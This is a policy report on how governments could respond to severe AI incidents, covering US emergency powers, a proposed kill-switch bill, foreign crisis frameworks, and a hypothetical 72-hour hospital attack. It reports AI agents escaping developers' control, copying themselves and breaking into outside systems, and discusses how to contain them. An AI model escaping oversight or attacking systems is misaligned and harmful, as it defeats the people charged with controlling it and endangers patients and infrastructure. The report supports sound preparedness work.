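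On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, hours before a strike. Truman argued that the war effort needed steel and that the Constitution gave him the authority to do this. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the seizure. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents this kind of power and decided not to.

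Judges now rely mainly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and uncertain when Congress has been silent. A president can lawfully act against Congress's wishes only if the Constitution gives the power to do so to the president alone.

A court reviewing an order to shut down an AI service would therefore start with the law the government cited. If export law covers online access, the June order had a strong legal basis. If it does not, the order would depend on the president's constitutional powers, and Anthropic's lawyers could cite the House's vote on remote access to argue that Congress had kept this power for itself. That vote would be weaker evidence than in the steel case, where Congress had rejected giving the president the power he claimed. Just Security, a legal journal,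 predicts that courts would quickly block any licensing system for AI models that has no plausible basis in statute.

Free speech is another possible objection. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether model weights count as speech but recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing system.

These limits would probably matter less during an obvious attack. Presidents have some authority of their own to repel sudden attacks, and few judges would order a company to restart an agent that was disabling hospitals. Courts also move slowly. A judge ruled against Truman's steel seizure after 21 days, and the Supreme Court did so after 55. The export controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days. The steel case therefore protects companies better against a long shutdown than a short one, though a short one can still do a lot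 of damage.

### A new emergency power

Congress could write a law for this purpose. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced such a bill in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

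The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would make large AI companies keep the ability to shut down their systems. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could order a company to slow, restrict or stop a model. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn its users and confirm that it had obeyed. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The smallest company covered would earn about $1.4 million a day on average from its model, so it could not afford to refuse for long.

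Supporters want the government to have what Lieu calls "clear authority and process" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*). The bill names who decides and requires the response to be proportionate. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider and would get an answer within another five days. It could also appeal to a federal appeals court. The model would normally stay off in the meantime. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the case for stopping access first and settling the technical dispute afterwards.

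The bill does not list the theft of model weights as an incident, and it excludes anything that happens during structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test of an unreleased model, so it might not have qualified, although the government could argue that agents on another company's servers were no longer being tested. The bill covers only companies that sell access to a model, so officials probably could not use it to stop a training run. However, it defines loss of control broadly, as a system pursuing any goal its developer or operator did not intend, which could include a coding agent that deletes the wrong files.

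Opponents of a shutdown power worry most about abuse, and they can point to the government's treatment of Anthropic. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to let the government use them for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects to using export controls selectively against a company the administration dislikes. The Cato Institute argues that if the restrictions were legal and necessary, the government should have applied them to other companies' models too.

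Judicial review may offer little protection against this. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) reports that the supply chain label was still in force in mid-June, although some legal commentators had predicted in March that it would quickly fail in court. It also notes that judges give the government a lot of leeway on national security.

False alarms are the other concern. If Anthropic's account is right, the government took a model away from all its users over something that older models could do. Anthropic's draft bill, which it showed lawmakers in October, would allow government action only against imminent, catastrophic risks, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). The bill sets the threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage and would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s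 proposed AI safety bill*). A high threshold would prevent some false alarms, but officials might not be able to show that an escaped agent was about to kill 50 people until it was too late to contain it. Anthropic also has an interest in making such orders rare.

A narrow law still looks better than the present situation. The government has already shut down a model without one, and in June it published neither its criteria nor its evidence. But the Kill Switch Act needs a tighter definition of loss of control and a time limit on orders, which could currently last indefinitely. The 15-day limit in the grid law would be a good template. Under that rule, the June order would have ended on 27 June unless the president had justified extending it.

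### Agreements signed beforehand

Governments can also settle many of these questions by contract. The James Madison Institute points out that no new law is needed for companies to agree to share new models with CAISI before release. It also warns that future administrations would use a regulatory choke point as a political tool. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important models, quick warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint work.

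Those promises mostly concern testing and research. An emergency agreement would need more specific terms, such as a phone line staffed day and night, a deadline for preserving logs, and a price for emergency computing power. It could also let government engineers watch a shutdown. The Defense Production Act helps somewhat, because it gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they cooperate under a government-approved agreement. FEMA used this provision in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies among competing firms.

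Such an agreement is least reliable when the company disputes the danger, as Anthropic did in June. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes mandatory testing by CAISI but would let the developer decide whether to release a model. It would also let the developer proceed if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observes that this makes the safeguard only as strong as CAISI's capacity, which is a serious problem for an agency with about 20 staff.

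The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance how to judge a technique for getting around safeguards. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it requires, and how easily others could find it. To assess the first of these, Anthropic and the government could have run the Amazon test on older models together before the letter went out. They would still need to agree on who decides, and a company is unlikely to agree in advance to accept the government's judgement unless it trusts the government to treat its competitors the same way.

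## How do other countries prepare, and how would governments work together?

Britain, the European Union, China and Australia would all handle a severe AI incident mainly with arrangements they built for other emergencies. China is the only one of the four whose national emergency plan names AI. The other three would often find it harder to respond, because the model would probably belong to an American company and run on servers they do not control.

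### Four systems compared

| | Who leads | What triggers action | What the authorities can order | Where AI appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The department responsible for the affected sector, with ministers meeting in COBR for the largest emergencies | Ministers' judgement, helped by a six-level scale for cyberattacks | Almost anything inside the country, under temporary emergency regulations | In the national risk register, as a long-term risk |
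| European Union | Member governments, while the Commission's AI Office supervises developers | A cyber incident that one country cannot handle or that seriously affects at least two | Restriction or withdrawal of a model in the European market | In the AI Act, which regulates models but is not a crisis plan |
| China | Local or provincial leaders, with the central government stepping in when they cannot cope | Four levels of severity | Very wide measures, including restricting internet access across a region | In the national emergency plan and separate guidance for companies |
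| Australia | For cyber incidents, the cybersecurity minister, with the Department of Home Affairs coordinating | For cyber incidents, harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data | Directions to infrastructure companies | In the National AI Plan, but not as a category in the crisis framework |

COBR, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, is a meeting rather than a permanent organisation. The prime minister or another senior minister chairs it, and the lead department does most of the work. If AI agents escaped, the lead would probably be the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which runs the AI Security Institute. But the health department would lead at first if hospitals were attacked, and the energy department would if there were a blackout, so Britain could repeat the problems that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found with lead departments.

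In Britain, a cyberattack in the National Cyber Security Centre's top category, a national emergency, immediately brings in ministers through COBR, the government's crisis committee. The centre categorises attacks mostly by their damage to services, the economy and national security, so the theft of an AI model's weights from an American company might be rated low until someone used the model against Britain.

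Under the UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations that have the force of an act of Parliament. The need must be urgent, and existing law must be inadequate or too slow. The act covers serious disruption to energy, money, communications or health services whatever the cause, so ministers would not have to establish whether an AI agent was malicious. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers could use them to shut down a data centre in the UK, but not one abroad. No government used these powers even during COVID-19. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, proposed narrower powers to regulate large data centres and give companies orders on national security grounds.

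The national risk register, the public version of the government's assessment of dangers to the country, first listed AI in 2023. It classed AI as a chronic risk, one that builds up over years, while cyberattacks and pandemics have emergency scenarios that planners can rehearse.

The EU has more power to regulate AI models than to manage emergencies. Since August 2026 the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's code of practice also asks developers to estimate when their models will pass the highest level of risk they have reached so far. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, point out that these estimates give authorities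 time to plan. But withdrawing a model from the European market would not stop an AI agent running on American servers from attacking a European hospital.

In a large cyberattack, EU governments would follow the cyber crisis blueprint they adopted in June 2025. National response teams share technical information through one network, senior cyber officials coordinate through another, called EU-CyCLONe, and ministers make political decisions in the Council. The blueprint is only a recommendation, and each country commands its own responders. The EU treaties leave national security to the member governments, so a French or German intelligence agency that learned who had stolen a model's weights might have no duty to tell the AI Office.

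### China's plan and Australia's missing one

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* calls China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. This slightly overstates China's preparation, because listing AI security does not establish what anyone should do in a crisis.

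In September 2025, a Chinese national standards committee called TC260 issued detailed guidance for companies that offer generative AI services. It sorts incidents into four levels of severity and ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. It advises companies to prepare, monitor, respond and recover, the same four phases that Chinese law sets out for other emergencies. It also recommends automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, add language on monitoring and assessing AI risks.

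Chinese officials can order broader measures than Western officials can. For example, they restricted internet access in the Xinjiang region for about ten months after riots in 2009. Such restrictions could help contain an AI agent that someone had already found, but they would not help officials find one.

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, write that China's current rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and make each frontier developer keep a safety policy that sets out in advance which dangerous abilities trigger which safeguards. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI have proposed a voluntary version, in which "yellow lines" call for more caution and "red lines" can stop a model's development or release. Zhang and colleagues compare their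 proposal to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. It could prevent some incidents but would add little to the response once one had begun.

Australia's National AI Plan, released in December 2025, leaves AI incidents to the existing crisis framework. In an Open Forum article, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors argue that officials would probably fall back on the cyber plan, and that it fits badly because some AI harms don't come from a compromised system. For example, a model could coach someone through making a biological weapon, or escape its operator and copy itself.

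The first example is convincing. The second is less so, because an agent that copies itself onto other people's machines has usually broken into them. The 2026 breach at Services Australia by OpenAI's agents fitted the cyber category well enough. The problem was that OpenAI reported it months later, to a general inbox.

Grundy and Sadler want Australia to have a dedicated plan for AI crises. Officials would get to know developers, data centre operators and AI safety institutes beforehand, so that the National Coordination Mechanism, which brings agencies and companies together in emergencies, could reach them quickly. The plan would also set out who may restrict a model, roll back a service or isolate a system. Australia's critical infrastructure law already lets the government direct companies in a serious incident and, as a last resort in a cyberattack, send in its signals intelligence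 agency. Grundy and Sadler want that law to cover large AI data centres more clearly.

### Countries with no frontier developer

Most countries, like Australia, can suffer harm from an AI incident while the model, its developer and most of the logs are abroad. Their police can seize a server at home, and their regulators can block a service or fine a local subsidiary. But neither can switch the model off at its source or check whether the developer has found every copy of an agent.

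Countries can also suffer from another government's response. When a US government order took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, a hospital in Brisbane or Lisbon that relied on one of them would have needed a replacement that night, although neither Australia nor Portugal had any part in the decision.

These governments do have some bargaining power. Victims hold part of the evidence, as they did in the Hugging Face break-in, so a government that quickly collects logs from its own hospitals and banks will have evidence the developer needs. It can also make emergency contacts and access to records a condition of public contracts.

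The rules written after a crisis may matter as much as the response to it. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) warn in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study from the British institute Chatham House, that developing countries had little say in the banking rules written after the 2008 financial crisis, even though it hurt them too.

### Notifying other governments

The best-known duty to warn other countries came from the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government announced nothing until 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

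The convention applies when a release of radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. The country where the accident happened must "forthwith" tell the countries that may be affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. That country must report the time, place and nature of the accident, then add information as it becomes available, including the "assumed or established cause". Governments must also keep a contact point available around the clock.

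Much of this would suit AI incidents. Officials could alert other countries before any harm occurred abroad, and report a suspected cause before proving it. An AI version could begin with a credible report that an agent had left its developer's control and could reach foreign systems. The first message might contain only the time, the kinds of systems at risk, any known network addresses and a phone number.

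AI incidents can be harder for other countries to detect than nuclear accidents. Swedish instruments could pick up fallout from Chernobyl whether or not Moscow admitted the accident, but they could not detect a file being stolen in another country. Even when other countries detect an accident, the government responsible may deny it. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that there had been an accident.

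### Experts who can call each other

Wilkinson and colleagues compared the responses to the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19. They think international cooperation went best in 2008, when every major economy was in trouble at once, regulators understood how the damage was spreading, and central banks already had the power to act. During COVID-19, governments argued about the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization could not make them cooperate.

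WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Companies and the NCSC, then only months old, shared information quickly and informally. About a third of the health service's trusts were affected, and some shut down their own systems because they had not received central advice early enough. An independent researcher stopped the spread by registering a web address. The case is stronger evidence for the value of informal contacts between experts than for that of the official response.

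By these criteria, an AI incident could go as badly as COVID-19, because governments might dispute who caused it and one country could benefit from a theft of model weights. But three cases are too few to prove which conditions matter most, and the study focuses more on the rules that follow a crisis than on the first day of a response.

Its most practical suggestion is to write agreements beforehand, in separate parts that governments can adopt as needed. American officials had a full draft of limits on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before countries agreed to them in 2016. A draft agreement on AI could cover notification and record preservation without settling harder arguments about regulation.

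Wilkinson and colleagues also want AI safety institutes to have formal roles in a crisis. The institutes already test models together, so their staff know each other and use the same technical terms. But these ties are fragile, as the turnover at CAISI and the break in the British institute's access to American models showed in 2026. Personal contacts may leave their jobs or need permission to talk, so each institute would need a staffed duty desk and standing authority to share basic technical facts.

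### Getting records, samples and shutdowns from abroad

The United States, Britain, Australia and most EU countries belong to the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime. Its members run a 24-hour network that investigators can use to ask other countries to preserve data. Reading the data usually requires a formal legal request, which can take months. Britain and Australia also have agreements that let their investigators send some orders directly to American companies. These agreements cover customers' data, so they might not cover the logs of a developer's own tests.

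China does not belong to the convention, so an investigator in London who needed records from a Chinese cloud company would have to go through slower police or diplomatic channels.

After a biological attack, laboratories in several countries would need samples of the pathogen, but governments may not share them freely. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization after an Australian company used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesia feared it could not afford. Governments did not agree on a system linking the sharing of flu viruses to access to vaccines until 2011. A country that captured a copy of a dangerous AI agent might similarly want the developer's analysis, or a repair for its own systems, in return for sharing the copy.

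No country has a general right to make another shut down a server. In 2015 UN members endorsed a voluntary norm that governments should respond to appropriate requests to curb attacks launched from their territory against another country's critical infrastructure. More than 100 countries have since joined a UN directory of contacts for cyber incidents, where officials can at least find whom to call.

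Police can coordinate large shutdowns when they have time. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took control of the servers behind Emotet, a criminal network that infected computers around the world. German investigators had started work on the case in 2018.

An agent that was copying itself would keep doing so during that time, and one missed server might be enough for it to start again. If it was running in ten countries, and each government had an independent 90 per cent chance of acting within a day, the chance that all ten would do so would be only about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰). The first call should therefore usually go to the cloud company, with the foreign government told at the same time. The caller should give exact addresses and times and say what evidence to keep.

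### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have not publicly explained how it would work. An earlier channel, which began with a first official meeting in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue under the next American administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. The United States sent technical experts to the Geneva meeting, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes as a mismatch. Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

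Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (Xiao (2026), *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York and kept it separate from the dispute over chip exports (Stanciuc (2026), *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Both governments announced the channel within a week. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one says "SI", for "Super Intelligence", instead of AI. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News (2026), *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

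Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue would also cover how to test models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, neither side had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Xi called for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round of talks as due that month. It is unclear whether that round took place.

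The United States and China have yet to settle which incidents they must report to each other, how quickly, what information they should share and what happens if one fails to report, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The article also says they need a common definition of a serious loss of control. Without one, American officials might treat an AI system's escape as a minor test failure while Chinese officials expected a call.

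A direct line between governments also helps only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, although the two militaries had had a direct line since 2008. A channel for AI incidents would be more dependable if duty officers tested it routinely and could exchange technical facts without first asking a minister.

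### Sharing or staying silent

Governments do not have to choose between telling a rival everything and telling it nothing.

| What a government could share | How it would help | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| An agent has escaped, and nobody ordered it to attack | Other countries are less likely to mistake it for an attack | An embarrassing failure |
| The addresses and files the agent uses | Others can block it and search for copies | How investigators are tracking it |
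| The software flaw it exploits | Others can repair their systems | A way into any system without the repair |
| What the model can do | Others can decide what to protect first | How far ahead its developer is |
| A copy of the model | Others can study it | The model itself |

If AI agents being tested by an American company broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese investigators would see a damaged control system and an American model running on American servers. The research centre Tsinghua CISS warns that governments could easily misread AI-enabled cyber incidents as intentional escalation. Players in a RAND exercise leaned towards treating an attack as an act of war when they suspected China. A call from Washington within the hour would give Beijing a reason to wait before retaliating.

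Chinese officials might not believe an American call saying the incident was an accident, since a government that had planned an attack could say the same. The Americans would need to offer something Chinese engineers could check, such as the agents' addresses and when each server would go offline. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina suggests joint or parallel exercises on AI risks. These would let each side learn what a genuine alert looks like before it has to judge one.

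Information about software flaws is harder to share. Since 2021, companies that sell network products in China have had to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days, and Microsoft has suggested that the Chinese state may be using the rule to collect them. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use. A government should usually have a fix ready before it tells a rival about a flaw, unless the agent is already using the flaw to attack the rival.

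A government can more easily justify staying silent after a theft of model weights, because the country it would warn may have stolen them. It could still give close allies the information they need to protect themselves. Approaching the suspected government makes sense only when its help in containing the weights is worth more than secrecy.

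## What should a response plan contain?

A response plan for a severe AI incident should specify who acts first, which steps they can take without approval, and who checks the developer's account of the incident. The published designs agree on most of this, but they disagree about who should lead and how much the law should require of developers.

### What the published designs add

In 2024 Wasil and colleagues divided crisis response into detecting a threat, escalating it to senior officials and acting on it. Many of their proposals aim to get a warning to someone who understands it. Officials would regularly interview researchers at AI companies, place inspectors inside the companies as the nuclear regulator does at power plants, and staff a hotline with people trained to recognise an AI emergency. For the response, they proposed flowcharts, phone numbers for people at developers and cloud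 companies, and a short list of the most important actions. If a model showed signs of improving itself out of control, the government would have 48 hours to halt its development, secure its weights and assemble experts.

A new office would maintain these plans. *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, Wasil's companion article in Georgetown Security Studies Review, models it on the White House pandemic office that Congress created after COVID-19. That office clarifies agencies' roles, runs drills and advises the president directly. The article acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because scientists understand pathogens much better than frontier models and AI threats are more varied.

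The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, would rely more on existing agencies. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) calls for situational awareness, policy agility and incident response. Policy agility is the most original of the three. Federal rules typically take two or three years to write, while the length of software tasks that AI models could complete nearly tripled in the 180 days it took to produce the AI Action Plan. CNAS therefore wants "policy playbooks" alongside the usual incident playbooks. While an incident playbook helps CISA remove an intruder from a network, a policy playbook would list the laws the government could use if a new model could automate such intrusions, and the officials who must approve each step. Such a playbook might have spared the Commerce Department from improvising with export controls in June 2026.

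Other designs focus on whether plans would work. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) summarises a discussion among 36 experts from 12 countries, who warned that many organisations have never tested their response plans, that staff forget their training, and that procedures go out of date as models improve. The report recommends that, before releasing a high-risk system, developers demonstrate that they can respond to an incident. It also recommends emergency powers with explicit activation thresholds. These ideas had notable support among the participants, but no consensus.

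Plans can also fail because each organisation has written its own without seeing the others. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry of "if-then" commitments. A public authority would describe a set of scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would each state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. If a cloud company planned to wait for the developer, and the developer planned to wait for CISA, someone comparing their entries could notice before an emergency.

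The most practical timetable, though also the least developed, comes from *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), a blog post labelled as an early-stage proposal. It allots the first six hours to preserving evidence and the next 18 to verifying it. Officials make the main decisions on the second day, and public communication becomes urgent on the third. The post's main contribution is to separate responsibilities. A developer has the fastest access to the evidence but strong reasons to reach a conclusion that suits it, so an independent evaluator must check its account. Experts then diagnose the problem, and accountable officials decide which burdens society should bear.

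### Where the designs conflict, and what governments have adopted

CNAS wants CAISI to be the lead agency for AI risks. The Future Society's report warns against giving enforcement powers to bodies like CAISI, because companies show them unreleased models partly on the understanding that they are not regulators. That warning matters in an emergency, when CAISI's roughly 20 staff would also be busy examining the model. CAISI could still be the government's main technical adviser while another agency ran the response.

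The designs also differ on whether duties should be legally binding. Mengesha thinks sharing plans may improve coordination substantially even without legal commitments, whereas The Future Society's report favours enforceable duties. Some of its participants objected that duties imposed before any harm occurs would be speculative and hard to sustain politically. The administration has so far preferred cooperation. On 29 September 2026 it announced an executive order and an industry accord (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Six frontier developers joined the accord, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the industry set up a body to write its own safety and security standards (Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

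Several smaller proposals have made progress. CISA's January 2025 playbook followed two exercises. In the second, AI companies and infrastructure operators tested a draft, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

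| Proposed element | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents | CISA has published one, but companies need not follow it |
| Incident reports to the federal government | The task force has asked for them, but no federal law requires them |
| Named emergency contacts at developers | New York will require three from January 2027 |
| A board to investigate AI incidents | Members of Congress have proposed two versions |
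| A federal response plan with AI-specific triggers | No public sign of one |
| A registry of if-then commitments | No public sign of one |

### An annex or a separate plan

An annex to an existing plan would let officials keep using arrangements they already know, and CNAS takes a similar approach by updating CISA's playbooks. The argument for a separate plan is that an AI incident may fall under the cyber, biological and disaster plans at once, and an annex to only one of them would not cover the others.

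Existing plans may also be designed for too small an event. After an exercise on long cyber disruptions, a participant told MITRE (2025), a research organisation that works for the US government, "We were prepared for a cyber attack, not a cyber war." But a separate AI plan could have the same flaw.

The better choice is to add one short AI annex to the general plan and have the cyber and biological annexes both refer to it. The AI annex would cover only the tasks that other plans leave out, such as finding every copy of an agent, working with the developer and judging when a model can safely be restarted.

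### A fixed lead or one chosen by the type of harm

Choosing the lead agency by the type of harm puts the most knowledgeable agency in charge, and it works well when the harm is obvious. In an epidemic, for example, a health agency is better suited than CISA to run the medical response. But in an AI incident, officials may spend the first day finding out what kind of harm they face. An agency chosen in advance to lead in every case can start work before they know.

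The two can be combined. CISA could lead for the first 24 hours of any incident that might involve a frontier model. The Cyber Response Group, the White House committee that settles disputes between agencies, would then have to confirm CISA or name a successor. A scheduled handover would be less disruptive than the one from HHS to FEMA in March 2020. CISA would need to have money and the power to assign tasks to other agencies from the first hour, which HHS did not in 2020.

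### Automatic triggers or discretion

Low, fixed thresholds suit easily reversed steps, but even they can cause problems. Mengesha notes that triggers that go off too easily lose credibility and create pressure to relax them, while triggers set too high let harm build up unnoticed. Companies also resist written triggers because such commitments limit what managers can do later.

A middle option is an action that takes effect by default unless a named official blocks it. For example, if a developer cannot account for a running agent within an hour, its research network could go offline unless the CISA duty officer objected and recorded the reason. The network would also go offline if nobody could reach the officer. Disconnecting a model that hospitals rely on would be dangerous, so the default should apply only to systems that nobody outside the developer needs.

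### Central command or delegated action

The Coast Guard's rescues during Hurricane Katrina are a good argument for delegation, but people acting separately can disrupt each other's work. A hospital might wipe a server that the FBI is about to copy, or CISA might tell cloud companies to block an address through which the NSA is watching the attacker.

A workable rule is to let people act without central approval inside their own systems, provided they can reverse the action and preserve the evidence. They should need approval for anything that affects other organisations or systems in another country. There has to be an exception for immediate danger to life, so that a nurse, for example, can disconnect a faulty drug pump without waiting for approval.

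### A public plan or a secret one

In August 2026 the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, and lawmakers criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). There are good reasons to keep some details secret. Attackers who know that 20 simultaneous failures trigger a national response could cause only 19, and a list of the least protected water companies would help them even more.

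A county emergency manager or a hospital engineer without a security clearance cannot follow a secret plan, and outsiders cannot find its mistakes. Stock exchanges publish the price falls at which they halt trading, and the halts still work. Mengesha suggests publishing the scenarios and restricting the detailed responses, and CNAS would allow classified sections. The government should publish who leads, which steps are automatic, how a company can appeal and how the emergency ends. It can withhold phone numbers, detection methods and known weaknesses.

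### An invented example: 72 hours with an uncertain cause

In a hypothetical incident, the systems doctors use to order medicines fail at 14 hospitals in three American states at 2 a.m. on a Tuesday. By 5 a.m., two water companies have lost remote control of their pumps, and nobody has demanded a ransom.

At 8 a.m. an AI developer, here called Calder, phones CISA. Nine days earlier, 1.7 terabytes of data left its network in a transfer Calder cannot explain. The weights of its newest, unreleased model take up two terabytes, and transfer logs are missing for 31 hours around that time. Calder also runs thousands of agents in tests and is not sure that all of them stayed inside its network.

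A developer could plausibly be this uncertain. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI's staff did not realise their models had broken out again until Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

Officials have at least four explanations to consider. Someone may be using a stolen copy of Calder's model, Calder's own agents may have escaped, a software update may have failed, or the events may be unrelated. The table follows the design choices recommended above and counts hours from the first hospital failure.

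| Hour | Decision | Who makes it | Evidence | What can be undone | If the guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Switch to paper medicine orders | Each hospital's duty manager | The screens show unreliable doses | The switch | Some patients get medicines late |
| 5 | Convene the agencies and ask everyone to keep their logs | CISA's duty officer | Hospitals and water companies failed on the same night | Everything | Several people lose a night's sleep |
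| 7 | Take Calder's research network offline but leave its machines running | Calder, unless CISA's duty officer objects | The missing logs and unexplained transfer | The disconnection, but not the lost research time | Calder loses some work, and any thief still connected learns of the investigation |
| 12 | Assume that a thief has a complete copy of the model | CISA and the FBI, with CAISI's advice | The size of the transfer | The assumption, but not warnings already sent | Organisations rush repairs, and a few of these cause new faults |
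| 22 | Isolate 40 rented servers and save copies of their contents | The cloud company, at CISA's request | Traffic from the hospitals, and an agent's notes on one server | The isolation | Innocent customers lose service for some hours |
| 30 | Warn two foreign governments | The National Security Advisor | The intruder also used servers in their countries | Nothing | A warning may leak to the thief |
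| 44 | Leave Calder's public models running | The Principals Committee | No sign that they are involved | The decision, at any time | The attackers keep a useful tool for longer |
| 52 | Announce that an AI agent was involved, without naming a culprit | CISA's director, as the regular spokesperson | The agent's instructions, which an independent team has checked | Only partly, because some people will miss a correction | People trust the next announcement less |
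| 70 | Reconnect the hospitals a few at a time | Each hospital, after an outside team has checked its machines | No hostile activity for 24 hours | The reconnection | A hidden copy of the agent starts again |

The decision at hour 12 depends on how officials interpret the 1.7 terabytes. If the thief copied only part of the model, the file may be useless. But compression could have made a complete copy that small, and nobody can recover the missing logs in time. Assuming the copy is complete is sensible because the precautions are mostly ordinary repairs. If officials assumed it was partial and were wrong, the thief could use the model for weeks while nobody prepared.

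At hour 22 investigators read the notes that an agent left on a rented server. Before this, officials thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the agent used Calder's model. CAISI's specialists estimate that Calder's model would leave notes like these 80 per cent of the time, and another model 10 per cent of the time. The new probability is:

(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 67 per cent

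This justifies isolating the servers, but it is too weak a basis for publicly blaming Calder's model. The result also depends on the specialists' guesses. If other models would leave similar notes 40 per cent of the time, the probability that the agent used Calder's model is only 33 per cent. Isolating the servers would still be reasonable, because they were attacking hospitals whichever model the agent used.

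At hour 24 the Cyber Response Group keeps CISA as the lead because the main problem is still on computer networks, while HHS helps the hospitals move patients. Six hours later the National Security Advisor calls the foreign governments, gives them the server addresses, and says that the US does not know who controls the agent. Xiyue recommends contacting governments this way before any public attribution, so that they do not first hear an accusation on the news.

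Leaving Calder's public models running at hour 44 is the most debatable choice. The committee keeps them on because hospitals outside the affected states use them and a shutdown, though it might look decisive, would not stop a stolen copy. It asks Calder to watch for related accounts and agrees to reconsider if Calder finds one.

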